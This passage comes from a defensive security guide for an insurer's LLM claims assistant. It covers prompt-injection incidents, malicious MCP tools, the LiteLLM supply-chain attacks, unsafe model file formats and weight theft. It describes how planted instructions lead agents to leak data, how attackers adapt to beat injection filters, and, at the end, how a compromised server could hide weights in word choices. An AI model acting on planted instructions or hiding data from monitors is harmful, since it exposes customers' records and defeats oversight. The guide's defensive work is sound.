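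The insurer can fix this by sending the user's identity with each call. When a policyholder logs in, the web application issues a short-lived token that identifies them. Application code attaches the token to the tool's request, and the database returns only that customer's records. The model must not supply the identity, because an injected instruction could then change it.

Document search needs the same check, both between departments and between handlers and policyholders. Before the application picks the top five passages, it should exclude any that the user isn't allowed to read. If it removes them afterwards, a policyholder may get no passages, even though a permitted one ranked sixth.

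A tool that several companies share can expose one customer's data to another. Asana, which sells project-management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 with a bug that could show users other organisations' projects and tasks. Asana stated in a notice that the cause was not a hack (quoted in UpGuard, 2025). It found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline, fixed the code and notified customers on 16 June. According to Nudge Security, Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it. Asana also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually.

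Agents can also misuse each other's permissions. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni planted an instruction in a support ticket on ServiceNow, a platform for business workflows. The agent that read the ticket called on other agents that could read customer records and send email, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed and left the feature on by default, but it updated its documentation and warned customers.

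Giving an assistant only its user's access rights limits how much can leak but doesn't prevent leaks. In EchoLeak, Copilot had only the victim's own access, which was enough to expose data. If a claims handler can read every policy, a malicious email that the handler asks the assistant about could expose any of them. Restricting each handler to the policies behind 150 open claims would limit the exposure from one email to 150 policies.

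### When an approved tool changes

A security review covers a tool only as it was on the day of the review. The package postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email, worked as advertised for 15 versions on npm, a public code repository. Version 1.0.16, which appeared on 17 September 2025 according to The Hacker News (2025), secretly copied every email to the developer's server. The security company Koi discovered this and found that the whole change was a single line of code. The email service Postmark says the package impersonated it.

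Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Downloads can include repeated and automatic installations, so the true number could be much lower. The developer deleted the package from npm, but installed copies kept working. Koi advised users to uninstall it and replace any passwords they had emailed.

A public database listed this package as malicious on 26 September (OSV's *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025), nine days after the harmful version appeared. An organisation that waited two weeks before installing routine updates, and checked such databases first, would have avoided that version.

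The insurer should pin its tools, which means fixing the exact version and refusing any file whose hash doesn't match that version's. A tool on a supplier's server can change without the insurer installing anything, and so can its description, which goes into the model's prompt and may contain hostile instructions. The application can hash the descriptions and compare them at each connection, but it can't hash the code on the supplier's server, so the insurer also has to monitor the data those tools receive and return.

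Reviewers can check an update by comparing what the old and new versions can do, such as open network connections. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports this suggestion from a meeting of software-security practitioners. The postmark-mcp update might still have passed such a check, because the package already had permission to send email.

### Choosing the controls

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates agents on seven dimensions, including how far they trust outside data, what actions they can take and who decides their steps. It finds that more flexible agents are generally riskier. The insurer can therefore start by removing abilities that nobody needs. For example, policyholders who use the website don't need the assistant to send email, so the insurer can remove the email tool from their version.

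Handlers need the assistant to read email and send replies, but it can do these in separate steps. One model, with no tools, can read the builder's email and return only an amount, a date and a claim number. Ordinary code then checks the format of each value before passing it to a second model that can use tools. A free-text field such as "description of damage" could still carry an instruction, so the second model shouldn't receive it. The assistant therefore can't act on unusual details in the email without a handler's help.

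An allow-list of permitted destinations has to be narrow. In EchoLeak, the list included a service that could forward data anywhere. For the claims assistant, application code can take the recipient's address from the claim file, so the model never writes one. The website can also block images from loading in answers. The assessor should test each channel separately, because a control on one may not cover the others. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how an injection could make Atlassian's Rovo agent leak documents despite an organisation's restrictions on web search.

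Human approval can stop an unexpected message if the screen shows every recipient and the full text. OpenAI now warns ChatGPT users before the system opens an unverified web address, and the code editor VS Code asks for confirmation, according to ITmedia's *ChatGPTやClaudeが知らぬ間に操られる「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の脅威*. But approval takes time. If 5% of the claims assistant's 40,000 daily questions led to an email, handlers would have 2,000 messages to check, which would take nearly 17 hours a day at 30 seconds each. If only one message in 20 went to an address outside the claim file, checking just those would take 50 minutes. People who approve hundreds of harmless messages may also stop reading them carefully.

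No single control would have stopped all three of these failures:

| Control | EchoLeak | postmark-mcp | Asana |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-level rights at each call | No; the attack used the victim's own rights | No | Yes, if the server had enforced them correctly |
| Narrow allow-list | Yes, if it excluded services that forward data | Yes, if the mail server checked hidden recipients | No; the recipients were legitimate users |
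| Human approval | Only if it covered loading images | No; the tool added the recipient after approval | No |
| Pinned version | No | Yes, at 1.0.15 or earlier | No; the bug was there from the start |
| Separate reading and acting | Yes, if no free text passed between them | No | No |

### How well filters and architectures work

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, gives an agent office, banking and travel tasks and plants instructions in the data it reads. These were the original results for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

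| Defence | Tasks completed when not under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 58% |
| Filter that detects injected instructions | 41% | 8% |
| Agent picks its tools before reading outside data | 73% | 7% |

The filter stopped most attacks, but its false alarms made the agent complete far fewer tasks. Picking the tools first worked about as well against attacks and didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. But picking the tools first doesn't help when the user's own task needs the tool the attacker wants to use, for example when a handler asks the assistant to reply to the builder.

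An 8% success rate is still high when emails cost nothing to send. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent ten emails would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attackers can also learn from failed attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates in most of the original evaluations were near zero. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and found that few evaluations of defences used adaptive attackers. Different measures of success also made the results hard to compare.

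Architectural defences are designed to make an attack fail even when the model follows the hidden instruction. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. A second model, with no tools, reads the outside text and extracts the values the program needs. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before every tool call.

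If a handler asked for a summary of the builder's estimate, the program would contain no step for sending email, and nothing in the builder's message could add one. The message could still put a false amount in the summary, so the handler would have to check it. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without it. Some tasks are difficult for such a system because their steps depend on the contents of outside text. The protection also depends on the quality of its security rules, which someone has to write and maintain.

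The insurer may not need a model to write the program. Handlers ask for the same few things when an email arrives, so developers can write the steps for those tasks in advance and have the model only extract the values. For anything else, the assistant can draft a reply for the handler to send. An injection filter is still useful as an extra check and for raising alarms, but the insurer shouldn't rely on it to keep policy records private.

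### Running the tests

The assessor needs a dummy policy containing a random code, an account for each kind of user, and an outside mailbox and web server that the insurer controls. If the code reaches the mailbox or the server, the system has failed the test.

| Test | What a failure looks like in the logs |
|---|---|
| Email the insurer instructions to send out the dummy policy, then ask for a summary as a handler | A database request for a policy unrelated to the claim, followed by an email to an unknown address |
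| Repeat with instructions that use links, images and the translation service | A request from the browser or network to the test server, with the code in it |
| Log in as a policyholder and ask for the dummy policy and a memo for handlers | A record or passage that the user has no right to read |
| Install a harmless test version of the email tool that adds a second recipient | One recipient in the assistant's log but two in the mail server's; no alarm about the changed hash |
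| Change a message after a handler has approved it | The sent text or recipients differ from the approved version |
| Give the assistant ordinary tasks with awkward obstacles, such as a file too large to email | An upload to an outside site that nobody requested |

One harmless result from each test isn't enough. If 300 varied emails produce no leak, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar emails would cause one. They should also rewrite the emails after each failed attempt, because an attacker would do the same.

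The logs need to record who asked, where each piece of text in the prompt came from, which version of a tool ran, what data it received and whose rights it used. A failure in the first test might then look like this:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Web application | Handler asks for a summary of a new email on a burst-pipe claim |
| 10:02:12 | Web application | Text from an outside sender enters the prompt |
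| 10:02:14 | Policy database | Tool reads the dummy policy, which has no connection to the claim |
| 10:02:15 | Email tool | Tool sends a message to an address that is not in the claim file |
| 10:02:15 | Mail server | Message leaves the insurer's network |
| 10:02:18 | Web application | Handler receives an accurate summary |

The handler's question and the final answer both look normal. The first warning sign is the database request at 10:02:14. An alarm triggered by that request could block the email, but one triggered by the mail server's entry would come too late.

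## Vetting the software, model files and suppliers in the pipeline

Even if the insurer restricts everything the claims assistant sends, attackers can still steal the insurer's keys through the underlying software. Outside developers maintain the gateway that every question passes through, and an outside contractor has handled the claim files. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway library. The victims of the first attack included a company that supplies training data to several leading AI developers.

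### From a security scanner to a gateway

The first attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March 2026, attackers pointed the version tags of a Trivy component to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. A tag is a label for a specific version of a project's code, and anyone with enough access can move it. Projects that used these tags to download a trusted version got the malicious one instead.

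LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes its software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explain what went wrong (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The pipeline didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, so it picked up the malicious one. All of the pipeline's stages shared one environment, which also held permanent passwords for publishing releases, so Trivy could read those passwords even though it didn't need them.

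On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. Version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code when a program loaded LiteLLM, while version 1.82.8 ran it every time Python started, even for an unrelated program. Both versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

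The attackers' programming error helped expose them. The malicious code in version 1.82.8 started a new Python process, which ran the code again and started another, and this repeated until one developer's computer ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46 minutes and 47,000 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the servers, so its figures are probably the most reliable. LiteLLM warns anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day, and an assessor should check that whole period.

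PyPI also estimated how many installations take the newest version automatically. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so

119,000 / (152 × 1,700) ≈ 46%

of installations during the attack fetched a malicious version. PyPI gives a range of 40 to 50%. Many of those users may not have chosen LiteLLM at all, because other packages install it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them accepted the malicious versions.

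The number of organisations that lost data is less certain. In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations, but said the figure needed independent verification, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that 95% of the affected organisations were already exposed before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. Most of the 2,500 were therefore probably victims of the Trivy attack, and only about 125 were first exposed after the LiteLLM versions appeared.

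### What Mercor lost

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It does for them roughly what the labelling contractor does for the insurer. Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it and that outside investigators were examining the breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Fortune).

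The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer Fortune's questions about these claims, and it wasn't clear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the four-terabyte total as Mercor's own finding but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers' claims. That breakdown is 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but they don't confirm how much.

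AI developers were most worried that their training methods might have leaked. A supplier like Mercor may know how a customer selects its data and how it instructs the people who label that data. Because several competitors used Mercor, one theft could have exposed methods they were hiding from each other. Reports that the thieves had taken such material were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote.

A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor and begun an investigation, according to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web reported that OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects, and Digital Today reported that OpenAI said no user data had leaked. Pausing work keeps new material away from a supplier whose systems may still be insecure, but it can't recover material the supplier already held.

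### The key that nobody revoked

The second attack began on 27 May 2026, when someone at LiteLLM published by mistake a configuration file that contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, replaced the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes what followed.

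On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The system held a GitHub access token because its agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code on the code-hosting site. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited what it could do. It also counted as a login that had already passed two-factor authentication, so GitHub didn't ask for a second factor before sensitive changes.

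The attacker used the token to run jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. The attacker then tried to get a change approved in the repository that controls LiteLLM's releases and, when that failed, used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions. The change made the pipeline build LiteLLM from a malicious copy of the code.

A release normally needed approval from an account that worked only on one device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

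LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0, which stayed on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. Docker images, ready-to-run copies of the software, remained available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malware ran whenever Python started, as in March, and also searched for the login files of AI programming tools such as Codex and Claude Code.

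The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Socket, another security company, estimates that LiteLLM usually has about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in 104 minutes. The malicious version therefore made up only about a fifth of the expected downloads, less than half the share in March. More users may have locked LiteLLM to a specific version after the first attack, although the two companies may count differently and traffic varies during the day.

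About four and a half hours later, the attacker was testing stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use stolen accounts to run models at the victim's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. In a few cases the attacker also listed the victim's users and access keys. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

### What the changes after March missed

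LiteLLM had made substantial changes after the first attack. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes several of them, and Dholakia and Jaff had announced others in March.

| Change after March | Weakness it addressed | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing tokens that last only minutes | The scanner stole a permanent password | The attacker ran the real pipeline, which obtained its own valid token |
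| Separate environments for testing and publishing | The scanner could read publishing passwords | The attacker came in through the agent system |
| Fixed versions of build tools | The pipeline installed a malicious scanner | The attack used no malicious build tool |
| Signed Docker images | Users could not check who had built an image | The pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Approval from one office device | One stolen password was enough to publish | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week |

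These changes blocked the route the March attackers had used, so the October attacker couldn't simply upload a package with a stolen password and had to take over the whole release process. But the changes covered only the pipeline, and an experimental system still had a key that could turn them off. Wang concedes that the owner's token would probably have been enough to remove the approval rule even if LiteLLM hadn't relaxed it.

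In both attacks, LiteLLM had left a powerful, long-lasting credential in a system that didn't need so much access. The agents needed permission to propose code changes, but not to change the rules for releases. An assessor should therefore ask who can switch off each control, then look for that person's credentials elsewhere in the company.

### Why attackers want the gateway

A gateway saves developers from writing separate code for every model provider, and gives an organisation one place to track its spending. But it also holds the keys for every provider, so one successful attack can expose all of them, along with any other keys on the same machine. The malicious LiteLLM versions targeted keys, but malicious code in a gateway could also copy conversations. If the insurer's 40,000 daily questions were spread evenly, about 2,900 would pass through its gateway in the 104 minutes that version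 1.107.0 was on PyPI.

Attackers can also exploit flaws in legitimate packages. SC Media reported that criminals exploited a database flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure. The flaw let them attack any vulnerable gateway they could reach, without logging in.

Many organisations leave their gateways open to the internet. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways, nearly one in ten of which accepted a default master key or required no login. Wiz also found that an attacker with administrator access could use a feature for custom safety filters to run any code on the machine, and then steal the organisation's cloud credentials.

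Gateway logs can contain keys too. In March LiteLLM disclosed that some custom filters had copied request headers, including readable access keys, into its spending logs and monitoring records. LiteLLM has also seen Claude Code put a user's GitHub token in a response, so a gateway that logs responses would store the token. LiteLLM at first suspected that the October attacker had found the tokens this way, but later traced the break-in to the unrevoked master key.

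The insurer should keep its gateway off the public internet and run it on a dedicated machine that holds only the keys for the two outside services. It should store the policy-database and email keys where the gateway can't read them. The insurer uses only three models, so its engineers could also replace the library with a few hundred lines of their own code. They would have to maintain that code, but they would no longer depend on a package that handles more than 100 models.

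### A leak without an attacker

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code that contained a source map. Developers usually compress JavaScript before they release it, which makes the program smaller and hard to read. A source map links the compressed program to the original code so that engineers can trace errors, and it can include the original code in full. This one exposed about 512,000 lines of code to anyone who downloaded the package from npm.

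Anthropic said the cause was human error in packaging and that the leak exposed no customer data or credentials. The leaked files showed how the tool directs the model, which would help a competitor build a similar product and an attacker look for flaws, but they didn't include the weights of any Claude model. A few days earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed draft files in an incident that didn't involve the package.

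The insurer could make the same mistake on its website. If its developers upload a source map with the website's code, policyholders could read the original code and any internal comments in it.

### Model files that can run code

A model file needs to contain only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but some formats can also contain instructions for the computer to run. Python's pickle format, which many older model files use, stores steps for rebuilding an object. A step can call almost any Python function, including one that runs a system command. Loading the file runs these steps, so a malicious file can take over the machine before anyone uses the model.

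For example, an engineer at the insurer might download a stranger's insurance adapter to compare it with the company's own. If the engineer loads it on the training server, hidden code in the file could read the 60,000 claim files.

The safetensors format has no place for such steps. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of every matrix. The rest of the file is raw numbers. If one of the adapter's thin matrices has 16 × 8,192 numbers at two bytes each, its block must be exactly 262,144 bytes long. The software can reject the file if the sizes don't match, and otherwise it only copies the numbers into memory.

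PyTorch, a popular program for training and running models, can load older files in a restricted mode that allows only approved functions. This mode became the default in version 2.6, in January 2025. Three months later, PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious file could run code even in this mode in earlier versions, so users who had chosen it still needed to update.

Scanners check a pickle file, without running it, for functions that a model file should not need, such as those that start programs or open network connections. Many scanners use a list of dangerous functions, and no such list can be complete. Scanners may also fail to read a damaged or unusually packed file that Python can still partly run. The insurer should treat any file the scanner cannot read as having failed the scan.

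A model download can be dangerous even if the weights are in a safe format. The folder may also contain Python code that the loading software will run if the user allows it, or a template that adds hidden instructions to every prompt. No file scan can detect harmful behaviour in the weights, such as when someone has prepared a base model to leak the data a customer trains it on.

The insurer can accept only safetensors files and refuse any code that comes with them. If its engineers need a model that comes in another format, they can convert it on an isolated machine with no keys, claim files or network connection. They should then read the template and copy only the converted file to the training server.

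### Controls and what they would have stopped

The first two columns describe an organisation that uses LiteLLM, except in the row on expiring credentials, which concerns LiteLLM itself.

| Control | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Loss of Mercor's customers' data | Claude Code leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | No, but speeds up the response | No, but speeds up the response | No, but shows what Mercor held | No |
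| Exact version and hash | Yes | Yes | Only if Mercor had used it | No |
| Three-day wait for updates | Yes | Yes | Only if Mercor had used it | No |
| Signature check | Only if LiteLLM had already signed its packages | No; the signature was valid | No | No |
| Comparison with the public source code | Yes | Yes | Only if Mercor had used it | No |
| Credentials that expire | Probably, with separate build stages | Yes, if the May key had expired | No | No |
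| File check before publishing | No | No | No | Yes |
| Limits on what contractors hold | No | No | Would have reduced it | No |

The entries for Mercor assume that the thieves got in through LiteLLM, as the company's statement suggests.

#### Listing every component

Besides the models and datasets on the G7 group's list, a bill of materials for the claims assistant has to cover every software package, including those that other packages install, and the tools that build and test the application. A list limited to the servers that answer questions would have missed Trivy. Each entry should also show which machines use the component and which keys those machines can read.

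An assessor can test the list by naming a package and asking staff to find every copy. If the search takes two days, a thief who tests stolen keys after four and a half hours will have plenty of time to use them. LiteLLM advises affected users to replace every credential on the machine, and they can use the list to identify those credentials.

#### Fixing versions and waiting

The insurer should pin every software package, not only its tools. PyPI recommends doing this with a lock file, which records each package's version and hash. A version number or tag alone isn't enough. The Trivy attackers moved tags, and in October several general LiteLLM image tags, including "latest", pointed to the malicious build. Engineers should also pin build tools and Docker images by hash.

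Leaving a version unpinned is more dangerous when builds run automatically. A system that installs the newest LiteLLM once a day at a random time had about a 7% chance of doing so during the 104 minutes in October, and one that installs it every hour was certain to.

Fixed versions protect the insurer only until it updates, so PyPI also recommends waiting, for example, three days before installing a new release. Both LiteLLM attacks were over within three hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them. But waiting only helps if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. In March, it was found because a user's computer crashed, and in October, LiteLLM itself noticed the release. Less noticeable malware could go undetected for more than three days.

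Waiting is also risky when an update fixes a flaw that criminals know about. They exploited the LiteLLM database flaw within 36 hours, so a three-day wait would have left gateways open to attack. Tools such as Dependabot skip the wait for security fixes by default. The insurer can also skip the wait once an engineer has checked the update against a public vulnerability notice, and can take the gateway offline if the check takes too long.

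#### Checking the signature and the source

A digital signature lets a user check that a file came from the holder of a secret key or from a particular build pipeline. A user who checked signatures would have caught a package uploaded with a stolen password, if the project normally signed its packages. The check couldn't have caught version 1.107.0, because the project's own pipeline had signed it. In November LiteLLM switched to signing without a stored key, so there is no longer a key to steal. An attacker who controls the pipeline could still get a valid signature.

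The build records contained better evidence, because they named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" when LiteLLM's real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A person might easily miss the extra hyphen, but a program that required the exact name would have rejected the image.

The insurer can also compare a package with the project's public source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* warns that risks increase when the two don't match. In October the official source code for version 1.107.0 was clean, so a comparison would have revealed the startup files added to the package. This check fails if an attacker changes the public source as well. It also takes time, because a package can legitimately contain compiled files that aren't in the source, so the insurer might do it only for the gateway and the two tools.

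#### Making stolen keys expire

PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature gives a build pipeline a short-lived token for each release instead of a permanent password. Anyone who steals the token has to use it almost immediately. Malware running in the publishing stage could still use it in time, so scanners need to run in a separate stage with no publishing rights.

Expiry dates on credentials would have helped much more in October. If LiteLLM's master key had been set to expire after 30 days, it would have stopped working in June. Users could have protected themselves the same way, since an Amazon credential that lasted one hour would have expired before the attacker tested it, although a faster attacker could still have used it.

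Many model providers issue API keys that don't expire. The insurer can set a spending limit on each key, restrict its use to the company's network and replace it every month. If someone exposes a key, the insurer should revoke it and have another person check that it no longer works. An assessor can test several keys that the records list as revoked.

#### Checking what goes out

Before each release, a program should compare the files in the package with a list of those that belong there, and block the release if it finds any others. Anthropic could have caught the source map this way. The insurer should search its website and any software it sends to suppliers for keys, the system prompt, the adapter and claim data, then have someone download the published version and search again.

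#### Limiting what contractors hold

The insurer could have sent the 60,000 claim decisions in 60 batches of 1,000 rather than all at once, and required the contractor to delete each batch before receiving the next. A thief who broke in once would then have found at most 1.7% of the records. If each batch took two hours to prepare and check, this would have added 120 hours of work.

The insurer should also replace names and policy numbers with codes, and keep the list that links the codes to the originals to itself. The labelling guide is harder to protect because the contractor's staff need it to do their work, but not all of them need the whole guide. The insurer could show people who label water-damage claims only the rules for those claims, on a website it controls. They could still copy text from the screen, but a thief who broke into the contractor's file store would not find the complete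 guide.

The contract should require the contractor to report a breach within a day, keep each customer's material separate and list the software that handles that material. The insurer needs to know whether the contractor uses LiteLLM, for example, because a malicious LiteLLM update could expose claim files even if the insurer's own gateway is secure. To check that the contractor deletes old batches, the assessor can ask for a file from a finished batch, which the contractor should no longer be able to find.

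## Protecting the weights where they are stored and run

The insurer can require its contractor to delete old claim files, but it also has to track copies of its own model. Queries can recover only part of a model's weights, whereas someone who copies the adapter file gets the whole adapter. The file is 400 megabytes, so copying it takes a few seconds on a fast connection.

### Where the copies are

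| Location | Who could reach the weights | What the insurer keeps there |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Engineers, and any program they run | Old adapter checkpoints |
| Model registry, which stores finished versions | Anyone who can publish or download a release | Final adapter |
| Inference servers, which answer questions | Administrators, and intruders who exploit the serving software | Adapter or merged model |
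| Backups | Storage administrators, often under weaker rules | Copies of all the above |
| Partner clouds | The cloud company's staff, and other customers if isolation fails | Everything on rented servers |
| Laptops and phones | The device's owner, or a thief | Nothing, if engineers follow the rules |

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting outdated software, using stolen credentials, bribing staff, tapping cables and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Many of these routes work independently, so a strong defence against one doesn't make up for a weakness in another. If the insurer guards its inference servers but leaves the adapter in an open backup folder, a thief can still copy the adapter from that folder.

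According to RAND, one leading model, and arguably a second, has leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone posted them online about a week later. In 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. Both leaks apparently came from people who had received the weights legitimately.

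An assessor can search the insurer's storage for the adapter's hash, but this finds only exact copies. Checkpoints and merged models have different hashes, so the search should also cover file names, file sizes and the settings of every training job. Laptops need the same search, because researchers sometimes still kept weights on them, according to a 2025 talk by Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on the security of AI developers (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*).

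### RAND's five levels

RAND sorts defences by the attackers they should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
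| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outbound data, confidential computing, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

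RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving firmly into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. This was a personal estimate, since developers don't publish their levels. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the framework to training methods and concluded only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures.

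Developers' own documents mostly describe security targets. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a standard for misuse risks. One commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes that standard as SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. It covers criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks, but excludes states that specifically target the company. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights, although some of its controls still apply to them.

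Those exclusions remained in August 2026, when Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, could reliably stop state attackers who use newly discovered flaws, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company's report. Anthropic's report lists ten controls on the weights, but the company redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six.

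Governments have mostly let developers choose the security level. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to state which attackers they aim to withstand, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. That roughly matches SL3. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found that security commitments in the United States were not legally binding and that developers followed different standards, and it expected adoption to be uneven.

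RAND's levels also assume that sophisticated attacks need skilled people and a lot of money, and AI is making both less necessary. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The institute noted that the network had no active defenders, the model's safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the model extra starting access. A monitored company should be harder to attack, but an insurer can no longer assume that its adapter is too minor a target for a skilled attack.

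### Limiting how much data can leave

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out. If the claims assistant's 40,000 daily answers average 500 bytes, or about 80 words, it sends out 20 megabytes a day. The insurer could set a limit of 40 megabytes, which allows for busy days and leaves a thief about 20 megabytes on an average one. The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by that spare volume:

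| What the thief takes | Size | On a 1-gigabit line with no limit | At 20 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, two bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 7,000 days |
| Full weights, reduced to four bits each | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 1,750 days |
| Adapter | 400 MB | 3 seconds | 20 days |
| Adapter, reduced to four bits per number | 100 MB | Under 1 second | 5 days |
| One access key | 40 bytes | Instantly | Under 1 second |

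The limit protects a frontier model far better than a small adapter. Merging the adapter into the public base model increases the file size to 140 gigabytes, but this doesn't help because a thief can separate the adapter on the insurer's server before sending it.

A frontier developer has much larger files but also much more traffic. Copying out a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days at one gigabyte a day, but only one day at 1,000 gigabytes a day. The developer therefore has to separate the servers that hold weights from systems that legitimately send out large files.

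Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on how much data could leave its systems, and called them more experimental than its other controls. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would have great difficulty removing the weights before someone noticed. Setting them had also forced the company to find out what data was leaving. The limits were still on its list of controls in August 2026. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI blocks outside connections unless someone approves them, which restricts where data can go but not how much.

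RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work. Both could be right about different systems. The claims assistant sends only short texts, so a limit would rarely interfere with its work, but one could disrupt a training cluster that moves huge files all day.

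A limit on outbound data is usually weakest where it has exceptions. The insurer's servers also send logs and backups, and a thief could use any route the limit doesn't cover. To test this, the assessor can put a 400-megabyte file of random numbers beside the adapter and ask an engineer to copy it to an outside server, once at full speed and once in small daily portions. If only the fast copy triggers an alarm, the insurer should add up outbound data over weeks as well as minutes.

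### Checking answers for hidden weights

An intruder who controls an inference server could send out the model's weights by hiding them in the word choices of the assistant's answers. When two tokens are about equally suitable, the server could pick one to represent a 0 and the other to represent a 1, and users would still see normal sentences.

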